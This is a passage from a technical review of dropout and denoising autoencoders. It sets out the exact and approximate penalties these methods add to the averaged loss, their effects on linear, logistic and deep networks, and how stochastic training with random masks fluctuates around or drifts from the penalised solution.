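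Their formula also gives the slope of r, which is the identity plus σ² times the second derivatives of log p. If the data lie near a curved surface, log p hardly changes along the surface, so the slope there stays close to 1. Across the surface, log p falls off sharply and the slope drops below 1. The linear example above had the same pattern, with slopes of 0.91 and 0.09. The difference comes from the data, through the reconstruction error, since a general preference for flat functions would treat both directions alike.

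Alain and Bengio illustrated this by training a network with 1,000 hidden units on 10,000 points along a spiral, using noise with σ = 0.01. Arrows drawn from each input to its reconstruction pointed towards the nearest arm of the spiral. This is more an illustration than a test, because results varied with the random start and they showed the two most visually appealing runs. They also showed a network that went wrong away from the spiral because the noise was too small to put enough training examples there. The formula is exact only as the noise approaches zero, but the network needs enough noise to learn how to reconstruct inputs far from the data.

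Masking can even make a network more sensitive to its input. Suppose that two pixels are always both 0 or both 1, and that the noise blanks exactly one of them. The damaged input (1, 0) can only have come from (1, 1), so the best output is (1, 1). For (0, 0), the best output is (0, 0). Changing one pixel from 0 to 1 therefore changes both outputs of the denoising network, because it has learned that the pixels agree, whereas a network that copied its input would change only one.

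In 2010, Vincent and colleagues trained autoencoders with 200 hidden units on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, the hidden units learned to detect edges at particular positions and angles. With an L2 penalty on the weights instead, they learned only blob detectors at all ten strengths tried, from 0.0001 to 1. This rules out the idea that denoising is equivalent to L2 regularisation, but not that it is equivalent to a slope penalty, which differs from an L2 penalty in a non-linear network.

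### How the target changes the penalty

For a classifier, the slope penalty's pull towards zero suits the task. An autoencoder has to pass on differences between inputs, so the same pull works against part of its job. Bauer and Müller (2025), in *Noise & Pattern*, changed the penalty by changing the target. Their autoencoder repairs images with artificial defects, and they add the same small Gaussian noise ε to both the input and the target. To first order, the error for an input x without a defect is then

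r(x + ε) − (x + ε) ≈ r(x) − x + (slope − identity) × ε.

Averaging the square over the noise gives a penalty on the squared difference between the slope and the identity, plus a curvature term that becomes negligible as the reconstruction error approaches zero. The noise now pulls the slope towards 1 in every direction. In ordinary denoising, where the target is clean, the penalty still pulls the slope towards zero, and only the reconstruction error keeps it from shrinking in directions along the data.

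With noise in both the input and the target, the loss in the linear example is (1 − a)² v + 0.1 (a − 1)², which is smallest at a = 1 in both directions. The model then just copies its input, which is why Bauer and Müller also need the artificial defects. On MVTec AD, a benchmark of industrial defects, their full method ranked a defective image above a sound one 99.9% of the time, and they report that the noise improved detection. For claim 3, that training under noise amounts to something simpler, the important point is that the same input noise pulled the slope in opposite directions depending on the target.

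*Enabling hyperparameter optimization in sequential autoencoders for spiking neural data* (2019) uses a related method, coordinated dropout, which masks part of the input and never uses a value to reconstruct itself. In a linear autoencoder, this amounted to leaving the diagonal weights, which copy each value to itself, untrained. Preventing this copying greatly increased the error on the noisy observations but greatly reduced the error on the true signal underneath.

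### Denoising compared with training on noisy inputs

If noise were all that mattered, noisy inputs should help ordinary training about as much as they help denoising. Vincent and colleagues tested this in 2010 on three sets of digits with 10,000 training images each. Their denoising networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units and saw noise only during pretraining, the stage without labels. They compared these with a support vector machine (a standard classifier without hidden layers) trained on nine extra noisy copies of each image, and with an ordinary stacked autoencoder that received noisy inputs in pretraining only or in both pretraining and the later training with labels. In these comparisons, a noisy image is simply another training example, so an autoencoder pretrained this way presumably learns to reproduce the noise.

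Noisy inputs sometimes raised the error and sometimes lowered it slightly. Denoising pretraining was significantly better on all three datasets over a wide range of noise levels. Vincent and colleagues only plotted the noisy-input results, but they listed the test errors for ordinary and denoising pretraining, with the layer sizes tuned for each.

| Pretraining | Plain digits (%) | Rotated digits (%) | Digits on a random background (%) |
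|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 3.46 | 10.30 | 11.28 |
| Masking | 2.84 | 9.53 | 10.30 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 2.66 | 9.33 | 10.03 |
| Salt-and-pepper, extra weight on damaged pixels | 2.48 | 8.76 | 8.52 |

The 95% confidence intervals are between ±0.14 and ±0.29 points, so the gains over no noise are real. In the last row, the loss weights errors on the damaged pixels more heavily than errors on the others, which improved the results further. With masking noise, the extra weight helped on two sets but hurt on rotated digits, where the error rose to 10.36%.

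These results are evidence against treating denoising as a kind of noisy supervised training. They are weaker evidence about dropout, because the noise was only on the inputs, and dropout also masks the hidden units.

### Noise in the hidden layer

Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, add noise to the input, to the total that each hidden unit receives, and to the hidden activations. If the decoder is linear and the loss is the squared error, the penalty for noise on the activations is exact, however large the noise. It is the sum over hidden units of the noise variance times the squared length of the unit's outgoing weight vector. For masks, this is the expression at the end of the previous section, with the outgoing weights as the slopes and without the factor ½. For the toy network at the start, it gives the same dropout penalty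 of 5.

In a linear autoencoder, the penalty for input noise depends only on the product of the weight matrices, which determines the function the network computes. The penalty for masking hidden units also depends on how that function is divided among the units. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (2018) studies linear autoencoders whose encoder and decoder use the same weights, where dropout penalises the fourth power of the length of each unit's weight vector. Replacing one unit with two identical ones, each with its weights divided by √2, leaves the output unchanged but halves that unit's penalty. At the optimum, the weight vectors of all hidden units have the same length.

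Masking hidden units also improved denoising itself. Poole and colleagues trained two autoencoders on noisy patches of natural images, and the average error on new patches was 2.5 with hidden masks at p = 0.5 and 3.2 without. They then pretrained networks with 2,000 hidden units in different ways, trained them on labelled data either without noise or with dropout, and counted their errors on the 10,000 MNIST test digits.

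| Pretraining | Errors, no noise in labelled stage | Errors, dropout in labelled stage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 164 | 143 |
| Contractive penalty | 149 | 109 |
| Input noise | 145 | 128 |
| Input noise and hidden masks | 138 | 99 |
| Input noise and Gaussian hidden noise | 159 | 135 |

Dropout during training on labelled data helped after every kind of pretraining, including pretraining that had already taught the network to remove noise. For a plain autoencoder, adding input noise in pretraining cut errors by 19, using dropout in the labelled stage cut them by 21, and doing both cut them by 36. If both methods supplied the same robustness, combining them should have helped much less. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the counts have no reported spread across runs.

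Gaussian noise in the hidden layer did badly in pretraining, where Poole and colleagues observed that it "simply does weight decay", meaning an L2 penalty. The ranking was reversed in a purely supervised network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, which made 154 errors without noise, 110 with dropout, 92 with Gaussian noise whose variance grew with the activation, and 85 with Gaussian noise of fixed size. Gaussian noise does not switch units off, so on this task dropout's benefit did not require subnetworks. The reversal also means that an autoencoder is a poor guide to which noise will help a classifier.

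Poole and colleagues suggested that supervised training with noise pushes classes apart, because the noise spreads each example into a small ball in the hidden layer and a classifier can only succeed if the balls of different classes do not overlap. They did not test this hypothesis.

### Dropout without a reconstruction target

Dropout and denoising both apply a new random pattern of damage each time an example is presented, and both use the undamaged network after training. In both, the best output for a damaged input is an average over the possible originals. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that average is the probability of each label given the remaining units.

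The score formula has no counterpart for classifiers, however. A label is not a point in the same space as the input, so subtracting one from the other gives no direction towards more probable data. A classifier also need not restore a missing value that the label does not depend on. In the two-pixel example, suppose the label depends only on a third pixel. An autoencoder would still have to learn that the first two agree, but a classifier could ignore both.

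A network trained with dropout can also create the redundancy that makes its hidden layers robust, whereas a denoising autoencoder fills in a missing pixel using dependencies that the images already contain. When Vincent and colleagues trained their second layer, they damaged the first layer's activations but left its weights alone, so the first layer never adapted to the damage, as Poole and colleagues pointed out. Dropout trains all the layers at once, and the weights below a mask can change so that other units carry what a missing unit would have supplied. Those units may detect different things, or they may be the repeated copies that Srivastava and colleagues considered a poor solution.

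## Theory: the penalty that dropout adds to the averaged loss

Dropout's noise is usually too large for Bishop's small-noise expansion to apply. But when the loss is squared error and the masked units feed directly into a linear output, the dropout penalty has an exact formula at every noise level. Linear regression is the simplest such model, and the common claim that dropout is a form of L2 regularisation comes mostly from that case.

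### Linear regression

Linear regression predicts a target as a weighted sum of features, x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + …, so it is a network without hidden layers. Dropout multiplies each feature by its mask entry m, which is 0 or 1. Since m² = m, the average of m² is p, and the variance of m is p − p² = p(1 − p). The entries are independent, so for one training example the masked prediction has mean p × Σxⱼβⱼ and variance p(1 − p) × Σxⱼ²βⱼ². The average squared error of a random prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. Adding this up over the examples gives

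averaged loss = ‖Y − pXβ‖² + p(1 − p) × βᵀDiag(XᵀX)β.

X has one row per example and one column per feature, Y lists the targets, ‖·‖² is a sum of squares, and Diag(XᵀX) holds the sum of squares of each column. This argument goes back to Srivastava and colleagues. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024) set it out in *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model* and add that Baldi and Sadowski (2013) noted the same link. The formula is as accurate at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.99, because the average squared error depends only on the mean and variance of the prediction.

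Writing b = pβ for the weights after weight scaling and cⱼ for the sum of squares of column j, the same loss becomes

averaged loss = ‖Y − Xb‖² + (1 − p)/p × Σ cⱼbⱼ².

The factor (1 − p)/p is the variance of m/p, since p(1 − p)/p² = (1 − p)/p. Ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty) penalises all weights with the same strength. Here the strength for each weight is proportional to the sum of squares of its column.

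Take two training examples with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), targets 2 and 1, and p = 0.5.

| Method | Weights | Predictions (targets 2 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no penalty | (1, 1) | 2 and 1 |
| Dropout, after weight scaling | (4/7, 5/7), or about (0.57, 0.71) | 1.29 and 0.57 |
| Ridge with strength 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.4 and 0.8 |

Least squares fits both targets exactly, so its averaged loss is the penalty alone, 2 × 1² + 1 × 1² = 3.

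The first column has a sum of squares of 2 and the second of 1, so dropout penalises the first weight twice as strongly. Ridge penalises both equally, so the larger column keeps a larger share of its weight, because shrinking it worsens the fit more. If the columns did not overlap, dropout would multiply every least-squares weight by p, here 0.5. They overlap in the first row, so each weight is a little larger than that to compensate for the shrinkage of the other. The overlap covers all of the second column but only half of the first, so the second weight increases more.

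Dropout's predictions therefore do not depend on the units in which the features are measured. If a change of units makes the first feature's values ten times larger, the best weight under dropout becomes ten times smaller and the predictions stay the same, whereas ridge predictions change. For this reason, statisticians usually normalise the columns before applying ridge. With normalised columns, dropout is exactly equivalent to ridge with strength (1 − p)/p.

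Unlike a ridge penalty of fixed strength, the dropout penalty does not fade as data accumulate, because the column sums cⱼ grow with the number of examples. Clara and colleagues give an example in which the columns do not overlap and have equal size. Dropout then finds the least-squares weights, and weight scaling multiplies them by p, so the scaled weights cannot approach the true ones however much data there is. They also prove that the scaled predictions always fall short of the targets overall, even with more features than examples, when least squares could fit every target. Their main results show that training with a fixed learning rate does not settle exactly at the minimum of the averaged loss, but the formula describes that minimum correctly.

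### Classification and rare features

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended the analysis to generalised linear models, a family that includes linear regression and logistic regression, the standard linear method for yes-or-no classification. For these models the loss on one example is

A(z) − yz + a part that does not depend on the weights,

where z is the weighted sum of the features, y is the label and A is a fixed convex function. In logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, A(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ). Suppose that dropout masks the features and divides the survivors by p. The average of z over the masks is then the clean z, so the average of yz does not change, and the dropout penalty is the average of A(noisy z) minus A(clean z). The label has disappeared from it. Because A is convex, the penalty is never negative.

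In a generalised linear model, training to answer correctly under the masks is the same as training to answer correctly without them, plus a penalty on how much the total z varies from mask to mask. The penalty measures only robustness to the masks, whether the answer is right or wrong, so unlabelled data can help to estimate it. With 25,000 labelled film reviews, single words as features and the penalty in place of actual masks, Wager and colleagues raised accuracy from 87.78% to 89.52% by adding 50,000 unlabelled reviews. In a separate comparison, using unlabelled data improved on dropout in five of six document tasks.

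The exact penalty is hard to interpret, so they approximated it with a Taylor expansion of the same type as Bishop's. The penalty is then roughly half the curvature of A times the variance of z. The curvature for logistic regression is s(1 − s), where s is the predicted probability of the label 1. The variance of z follows from the variance of m/p and is (1 − p)/p × Σxⱼ²βⱼ². (The paper prints an extra ½ in this variance, but not in the final penalty.) Adding up over the examples i gives

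penalty ≈ ½ × (1 − p)/p × Σᵢ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) × Σⱼ xᵢⱼ²βⱼ².

This is Bishop's penalty for the cross-entropy loss, with a noise variance proportional to the squared feature. It is still a weighted L2 penalty, but the weighting depends on the model's predictions. For weight j, the strength is proportional to the sum of sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)xᵢⱼ² over the examples. At the best weights, this sum estimates the weight's Fisher information, which measures how sharply the loss curves around the best value and therefore how precisely the data determine it. Wager and colleagues therefore describe dropout as an attempt to apply an L2 penalty after rescaling each feature by its Fisher information. In linear regression the curvature is 1 everywhere, so the rescaling reduces to normalising the columns.

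Dropout lets a rare but useful feature have a large weight with little penalty. A word that occurs in 4% of documents has xᵢⱼ = 0 in the other 96%, so those documents add nothing to the penalty on its weight. In the documents that contain the word, the penalty is small if the word makes the prediction confident, because s(1 − s) is then close to zero. Additive Gaussian noise does not have this effect, because it penalises every squared weight in proportion to the uncertainty over all documents, including those without the word.

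Wager and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with 50 useful features, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. Both kinds had the same average square, so normalising the columns could not explain a difference. They ran the simulation 100 times with 75 training examples each, using roughly optimal settings for both methods, which for dropout meant p = 0.1. On examples where some useful features were active, dropout was right 73% of the time and L2 regularisation 66%. On all examples, they were right 55% and 53% of the time, with a sampling error of up to one percentage point. The overall gain is small because four fifths of the examples had no active useful features, and no method can do better than guessing on those.

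They built the simulation to match the theory, so it shows that the mechanism exists but doesn't measure how often it matters. They also say in a footnote that dropout favours rare, useful features only if they are "positively co-adapted with other features" in a way that allows confident predictions. In the simulation, the useful features came in groups of ten that were active together and had the same sign. This preference for co-adapted features fits poorly with the idea that dropout works by preventing co-adaptation.

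### Large weights

Wager and colleagues showed that the quadratic approximation is accurate for moderate predictions and poor for confident ones. Helmbold and Long (2015), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, therefore analysed the exact penalty for logistic regression and found that it behaves unlike weight decay. The table shows the difference for one feature that equals 1 and p = 0.5. Its last column is an L2 penalty whose strength matches dropout's for very small weights.

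| Weight | Exact dropout penalty | Quadratic approximation | Matching L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.098 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.229 | 0.210 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.329 | 0.141 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.002 | 12.5 |

The exact penalty levels off at 0.347, half of ln 2. When the mask removes the only feature, the model predicts 50:50 and has a loss of ln 2. When the feature stays, a large weight brings the loss close to zero. Helmbold and Long proved more generally that if all other weights are zero, the penalty can never exceed (1 − p) × ln 2 × (the probability that the feature is not zero), however large the weight. An all-zero model has a loss of ln 2, so even with dropout's penalty, a model can always lower its loss by using a perfectly reliable feature.

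With two features, the penalty depends on whether their contributions have the same sign. Let both features equal 1 and let the second weight be 2. With a first weight of 0 the penalty is 0.229, with 1 it falls to 0.162, and with −1 it rises to 0.428. An L2 penalty is the same for 1 and −1 and lower for 0. If the two features push the prediction in the same direction, each can compensate when the mask removes the other. If they push in opposite directions, one corrects the other, and removing either leaves a large error. Helmbold and Long proved that if the two contributions have opposite signs on any example, scaling up both weights together makes the penalty grow without limit. The penalty is bounded along some directions and unbounded along others between them, so it cannot be convex. The whole averaged loss is still convex, because it is an average of convex losses.

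These properties can help or hurt. In one of their constructed data sources, the first feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and each of the others agrees only slightly more than half the time, but a majority vote of the others is always right. With more than 125 features and p = 0.5, the classifier that minimises the averaged loss is wrong at least 10% of the time, because it relies too much on the first feature and the weak ones often contradict each other. A mild L2 penalty gives a perfect classifier. In another source, the best classifier needs a large weight on one feature. Dropout with p of at least 0.5 gives a perfect classifier there, while L2 regularisation at strengths from 0.01 to 1 gives one that is wrong at least one time in seven. So although logistic regression with dropout minimises a loss plus a penalty, no L2 penalty of fixed strength would have the same effect.

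### One hidden layer

If dropout masks only the hidden layer and the output is linear, the exact penalty that Poole and colleagues found for autoencoders applies to other networks too. For squared error and rectified linear units, Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2021), in *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control*, write it as

penalty = (1 − p)/p × Σ over hidden units of (squared length of the outgoing weights) × (average squared activation).

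As in generalised linear models, the penalty is independent of the labels and never negative. In linear regression the column sums of X are fixed, but here the activations depend on the weights below, which training also changes, so the penalty involves both layers. If the inputs are uncorrelated, have equal variance and are symmetric around zero, the penalty is proportional to the sum, over all paths from an input to an output, of the product of the squared weights along the path. This sum, the squared path norm, was already in use as a measure of network complexity.

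A formula for the penalty does not show that the penalty improves accuracy on new data, so Arora and colleagues bounded the Rademacher complexity of networks with a given penalty. This complexity measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels, and a low value limits the gap between training and test error. Their bound grows with the square root of the penalty times the number of hidden units. It assumes that the rectified linear function does not remove most of the signal at any unit, which depends on the data. The bound needs no separate cap on the weights. They also proved that dropout alone does not impose one. The penalty depends only on the activations, so a weight can be huge along a direction in which the data hardly vary.

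They also argued that dropout reduces co-adaptation, because for a fixed total contribution to the output, the penalty is smallest when all hidden units contribute equally. They trained networks to tell the digits 4 and 7 apart and measured how evenly the contributions were spread. A higher drop rate gave more even contributions and a smaller gap between training and test error at every width. Ordinary training without dropout also produced fairly even contributions, and the effect of dropout weakened as the networks got wider. Dropout also added noise to the updates, so the experiment doesn't show that the penalty alone caused these effects.

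### Linear networks and low rank

A network with one hidden layer and no activation function computes the same functions as a single weight matrix, but, as in a linear autoencoder, the penalty for masking its hidden units depends on how the two layers divide up that matrix. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* also covers networks whose two layers have separate weights, for isotropic inputs, meaning inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable. The averaged loss is lowest for the pair of layers with the smallest penalty, which is

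(1 − p)/p × (nuclear norm of the overall matrix)² / (number of hidden units).

The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which are the strengths of the separate input–output patterns that make it up. Cavazza and colleagues (2018) connected dropout to the nuclear norm in matrix factorisation, but obtained low-rank solutions only with a drop rate that adapts to the size of the factorisation. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* builds on their work and covers any fixed drop rate.

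At the optimum, dropout subtracts the same amount from every singular value of the true matrix and sets any that would become negative to zero. If the singular values are 3 and 0.5, for example, subtracting more than 0.5 sets the smaller one to zero.

| Where the masks are | Singular values learned |
|---|---|
| None | 3 and 0.5 |
| On the inputs of a single weight matrix | 1.5 and 0.25 |
| On 2 hidden units | 2 and 0 |
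| On 200 hidden units | 2.98 and 0.48 |

Masks on the inputs shrink both patterns in proportion, as ridge regression would. Masks on two hidden units remove the weaker pattern, which lowers the matrix's rank. With 200 hidden units, the masks have almost no effect because the network spreads each pattern over many units and their noise averages out. Calling hidden-unit dropout "equivalent to nuclear-norm regularisation" is accurate here, but the strength of the regularisation depends on the layer's width as well as on p.

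When inputs are not isotropic, the penalty can become nearly useless. Arora and colleagues found that in a deep linear network with a single output, dropout then only scales the least-squares solution down. With one hidden layer, this happens because the penalty is smallest when all r hidden units are exact copies of one another, where it equals (1 − p)/(pr) times the squared prediction. In the regression example, masking two hidden units at p = 0.5 gives weights of (2/3, 2/3), which is two thirds of the least-squares answer. This scaling would not change a classifier that uses only the sign of the output. Srivastava and colleagues thought the solution with many copies was a poor one, but in this model it is the best response to the noise.

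Low-rank solutions are useful for filling in a table from a few known entries, such as users' film ratings. One can write the table as a product of two thin matrices and apply dropout by removing matching columns of both. Arora and colleagues showed that the penalty is then a squared nuclear norm that gives more weight to frequently rated rows and columns. On 10 million film ratings with 70 columns, training without dropout ended with a typical error of 0.832 on test ratings. Stopping at the best point, chosen using the test ratings, would have given 0.790. Dropout with p = 0.7 gave 0.776. The theory of the nuclear norm helps explain this gain, although, as with the digits, the comparison includes the update noise.

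### Several masked layers

The formulas so far depend on the noise reaching the output without passing through a non-linear unit, or on the loss having a special form. Real networks usually have masks on several layers. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2016) studies networks with rectified linear units, squared error and masks on the inputs and all hidden layers, mostly at p = 0.5.

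Their smallest example has two inputs, two hidden units that each add up the inputs, and an output that adds up the hidden units, with all weights equal to 1. For the input (1, −1), the full network outputs 0. Of the 16 possible masks, the one that removes only the −1 gives an output of 8, two others give 4, and the remaining 13 give 0. When the target is 8, the ordinary loss is 64 and the averaged loss is 54, so the dropout penalty is −10. If the target were 0, the penalty would be +6. The masks shift the average output from 0 to 1, which is closer to a target of 8 but further from a target of 0, much as the curvature term in Bishop's expansion could help or hurt. Because the dropout penalty can be negative and depends on the labels, it is a penalty only by definition, and it no longer measures the network's complexity separately from its fit.

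Some properties of the simpler cases still hold. Helmbold and Long proved that rescaling weights between layers leaves the averaged loss unchanged (with matching changes to the constants), and that rescaling the input features doesn't change how well the best network fits. Weight decay has neither property. For a network with one hidden layer and a single non-zero training input, they showed that a strong enough L2 penalty makes it optimal to set all weights to zero, and the strength required depends on the units of the input.

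They also report that the dropout penalty can grow exponentially with depth while the L2 penalty grows roughly linearly. This holds for a family of networks whose output grows exponentially with depth, although no single weight exceeds 1. At p = 0.5, for a network that fits its target with equal weights and 64 units in every layer, their formula gives a penalty of 3% of the squared output with two layers of weights and 17% with ten. So for a fixed output, the penalty grows only modestly with depth. Dropout heavily penalises large outputs, which a deep network can produce from small weights that weight decay would barely penalise.

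Their most surprising result is that dropout can favour negative weights even on a simple task that positive weights are enough to fit. The target is 1 when all inputs are 1 and 0 when all inputs are 0. With two inputs and p = 0.5, dropout turns the input (1, 1) into (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, 2) or (0, 0). A network with only positive weights gives a larger output for (2, 2) than for (2, 0), although the target is the same. A negative weight can remove this variation. If one hidden unit computes x₁ and another computes x₂ − x₁ when that is positive and zero otherwise, their sum is 2 whenever at least one input survives. With many copies of this pair, to average out the masks on the hidden units, the averaged loss comes close to 0.1, while no network with only positive weights can get below 0.125.

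The unit that computes x₂ − x₁ is useful only in combination with the unit that computes x₁, so dropout has created co-adaptation in the usual sense. Arora and colleagues explicitly disagree with Helmbold and Long and say that dropout prevents co-adaptation. The two results are compatible because they concern different settings and different definitions. Arora and colleagues masked only the hidden layer, so the weights below it had no noise to cancel, and they used "co-adaptation" to mean unequal contributions from the hidden units.

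The example is evidence both for and against the noise-robustness account. The network does learn to withstand the masks very effectively. But the code it learns protects against missing inputs on a task where no real input is ever missing, and that code does not make the network more accurate on clean data. Helmbold and Long suggested that dropout may work less well where a layer with few active units feeds a wider one, because the wide layer can use part of its capacity to suppress the noise from the masks.

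## Theory: training with random masks, step by step

The penalties so far all come from the averaged loss, which training never computes. Each step uses the gradient under one random mask, which is the gradient of the averaged loss plus the update noise. Claim 3, that training under noise amounts to something simpler, describes only the averaged loss. The update noise averages to zero over the masks for fixed weights, but the weights change after each step, and each step adds new noise. The noise therefore need not cancel out over many steps, and training need not end at the minimum of the averaged loss.

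### Linear regression

In the regression example from the previous section (features (1, 1) and (1, 0), targets 2 and 1, p = 0.5), the averaged loss is lowest at weights (8/7, 10/7) before weight scaling. Suppose training starts there and the loss is half the squared error. The next step depends on the mask.

| Features left on | Change in weight 1 | Change in weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| both | −5/7 × learning rate | −4/7 × learning rate |
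| only feature 1 | +5/7 × learning rate | 0 |
| only feature 2 | 0 | +4/7 × learning rate |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

Each column adds up to zero, as it must at a minimum, but three of the four masks move the weights away from that minimum. Later steps move them back on average, while new masks keep disturbing them, so the weights never settle. The first weight eventually fluctuates around 8/7, with a standard deviation of about 0.035 at a learning rate of 0.01 and about 0.12 at a learning rate of 0.1.

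Clara and colleagues proved that this happens in general when the learning rate is fixed and each step applies one mask to the whole data set. The mean of the weights over all possible mask sequences converges exponentially fast to the penalised solution, so the penalty account is correct about the mean. The spread around that mean also converges exponentially fast, but usually to a nonzero limit. The limit is zero if the feature columns are orthogonal, because each weight's gradient then does not depend on which other features are on and is zero at the penalised solution under every mask.

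They also proved a lower bound on the gap. If the columns are linearly independent and each overlaps with at least one other, the variance of the weights exceeds that of the penalised solution by at least an amount proportional to (learning rate) × p(1 − p)². (The penalised solution also varies, because the labels are noisy.) So the gap remains however long training runs, but a smaller learning rate reduces it.

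This extra randomness does not help the model. Clara and colleagues extended a classical theorem of statistics to show that, among estimators that are linear in the targets and have the same mean, the penalised solution has the smallest variance. Dropout's final weights have the same mean in the limit but more variance, so their squared error on new data is larger on average. In the example the increase is tiny. At a learning rate of 0.01, the fluctuation raises the averaged squared error from 1.857 to about 1.859. But the contributions of all the weights add up, and Clara and colleagues warn that the total can be large when there are many weights.

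Averaging the weights over all steps so far removes the gap. After k steps, the squared distance between this running average and the penalised solution is at most of order 1/k. The bound also contains a term that shrinks like 1/k² but is multiplied by 1/(learning rate × p)³, so this term can dominate for a long time when the learning rate is small.

Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu (2026), in *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models*, derived the distribution of the fluctuating weights. If two runs use the same masks but start from different weights, the distance between them shrinks exponentially, so the weights settle into the same distribution wherever they start. This holds even with more features than examples, when the result of gradient descent without dropout would always depend on its starting weights. They also showed that the spread shrinks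 with the square root of the learning rate, which is roughly the pattern in the example, and that the distribution approaches a normal one as the learning rate goes to zero. The error of the running average is also normal, which they used to compute confidence intervals during training. They extended the theory to steps that use one random example each, which is closer to practice than using one mask for the whole data set.

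So claim 3 holds in linear regression, except that dropout's weights fluctuate around the penalised solution unless a small learning rate or averaging removes the fluctuation. In linear regression the gradient is a linear function of the weights, so its average over the fluctuating weights equals the gradient at their mean, and the fluctuation cannot move that mean. In a network with hidden layers the gradient is not linear, and the update noise can change where training ends up on average.

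### Wide networks with one hidden layer

Chizat and colleagues asked what dropout does as a network's width n grows. The network's output is the average of the contributions of its n hidden units. Dropout masks some of these units and divides the contributions of the rest by p.

In each training step, the mask changes the output, and so the error, and also determines which units' weights change. The penalty exists only because the same mask does both. In the toy example at the start, two units with activations 1 and 2 and weights of 1 had to add up to 3. The first unit's weight changes only under the two masks that leave that unit on, which give outputs of 6 and 2. These average 4, which is 1 too high because the unit's own contribution has been doubled, so the average step makes the weight smaller. If a second, independent mask determined which weights change, the average output would be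 3, the average gradient would be zero, and there would be no penalty.

In a wide network, one unit contributes only about 1/n of the output, so scaling it up has little effect. The penalty can persist only if p shrinks like 1/n, so that a fixed number of units stay on however wide the network is. Dividing by p then makes the remaining units' steps about n times larger, so the learning rate has to shrink at least as fast as 1/n to keep those steps bounded.

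Chizat and colleagues made this precise with two quantities. The effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by p, sets the size of an active unit's step. The expected number of active units is n × p, and they work with its inverse. The outcome depends on how both quantities behave as the width goes to infinity.

| Effective learning rate | Expected number of active units | What remains of dropout |
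|---|---|---|
| stays above zero | grows without limit | random thinning of the gradient |
| goes to zero | grows without limit | nothing |
| goes to zero | stays fixed | the penalty |
| stays above zero | stays fixed | penalty, thinning and a noisy output |

The top row covers two of Chizat and colleagues' phases, one with a fixed learning rate and one in which the learning rate and p shrink together. They derived the bottom row informally, without proving it. Both rows with a penalty need a learning rate of order 1/width or smaller, which they call impractical because training becomes very slow. To get the penalty, they suggest adding it directly to the loss, which works at larger learning rates.

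With an ordinary learning rate and a fixed p, dropout in a very wide network is equivalent to a simpler procedure. This procedure runs the full network without a mask, computes the gradient, discards the updates of a random share 1 − p of the units, and divides the others by p. Given the same masks, the two procedures move each unit along almost the same path over any fixed number of steps. Claim 3 fails here because the thinned gradient equals, on average, the gradient of the ordinary loss. For linear regression, Clara and colleagues proved that thinning the gradient after computing it leads to the ordinary least-squares solution.

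It is less clear why thinning should help. Chizat and colleagues offer an explanation based on step size. At p = 0.5, half of the units take steps twice as long and the other half take none, so the average step is unchanged. The change in the loss after a step depends mainly on the average step size and, in typical networks, much less on how step size varies between units. So some units can take steps that would be too long if every unit took them. This argument concerns how quickly the training loss falls and does not imply better accuracy on new data.

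Their experiments gave mixed results. In a synthetic task with 500 training examples and a drop rate of 0.3, the weights under dropout stayed closer to those under thinning than to those under plain gradient descent, especially in wide networks and early in training. But plain gradient descent and thinning both gave lower losses than dropout, so the noise in the output hurt performance. They also trained networks of width 4,000 to tell the digits 4 and 7 apart, with drop rates from 0.1 to 0.4. Thinning alone came close to dropout's performance and matched its faster start. Masking the output with one mask and the gradient with another was no better than thinning alone, and sometimes worse. Using the same mask for both, which is standard dropout, restored the advantage. These last two procedures differ only in the penalty, so the penalty still helps at this width, though thinning accounts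 for most of the gain on this task. The comparison uses the lowest test loss reached during training, which makes every method look slightly better than it is.

The theory has several restrictions:

- The network has one hidden layer, and dropout does not act on the inputs. The number of inputs does not grow with the hidden layer, so there is no reason for a penalty from masking them to disappear.
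- The proofs use squared error, although Chizat and colleagues expect the cases without a penalty to extend to any smooth loss.
- Each unit's contribution has to be smooth and bounded, which excludes ordinary rectified linear units with unrestricted weights.
- Every step applies one mask to the whole training set. Standard dropout draws a new mask for each example, so a unit that is off for one example in a batch still learns from others, and the thinning is probably milder.

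The comparison with thinning covers a fixed number of steps while the width grows, so a weak penalty might still matter over a long training run. In *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024) kept the network's size fixed and studied training after the network fits its data exactly. Ordinary gradient descent stops when it reaches one of the many exact fits, but dropout keeps moving the weights slowly from one exact fit to another. They proved that, as the learning rate and the drop rate go to zero, this drift follows the direction along the exact fits that lowers the dropout penalty most steeply.

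In the toy example, the network fits exactly whenever the two contributions add up to 3. If only the output weights change, the drift moves the contributions from 1 and 2 to 1.5 and 1.5, which lowers the sum of their squares from 5 to 4.5 and keeps the output at 3. The drift takes on the order of 1/(learning rate × (1 − p)/p) steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and p = 0.9, that is about 900 steps, nine times the corresponding scale for fitting the data. Many training runs are much longer than that.

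Claim 3 therefore has some support even at small drop rates, where the penalty is too weak to affect the initial fit but can still determine which exact fit training reaches. With one hidden layer and a smooth version of the rectified linear function, the penalty that Arora and colleagues derived drives the drift. For several hidden layers, the proof covers Gaussian noise that multiplies the activations, but it gives no simple formula. A drop rate of 0.5 is well outside the limit. Shalova and colleagues also found that a version of random batching causes no drift on this time scale or on one longer by a factor of 1/(learning rate).

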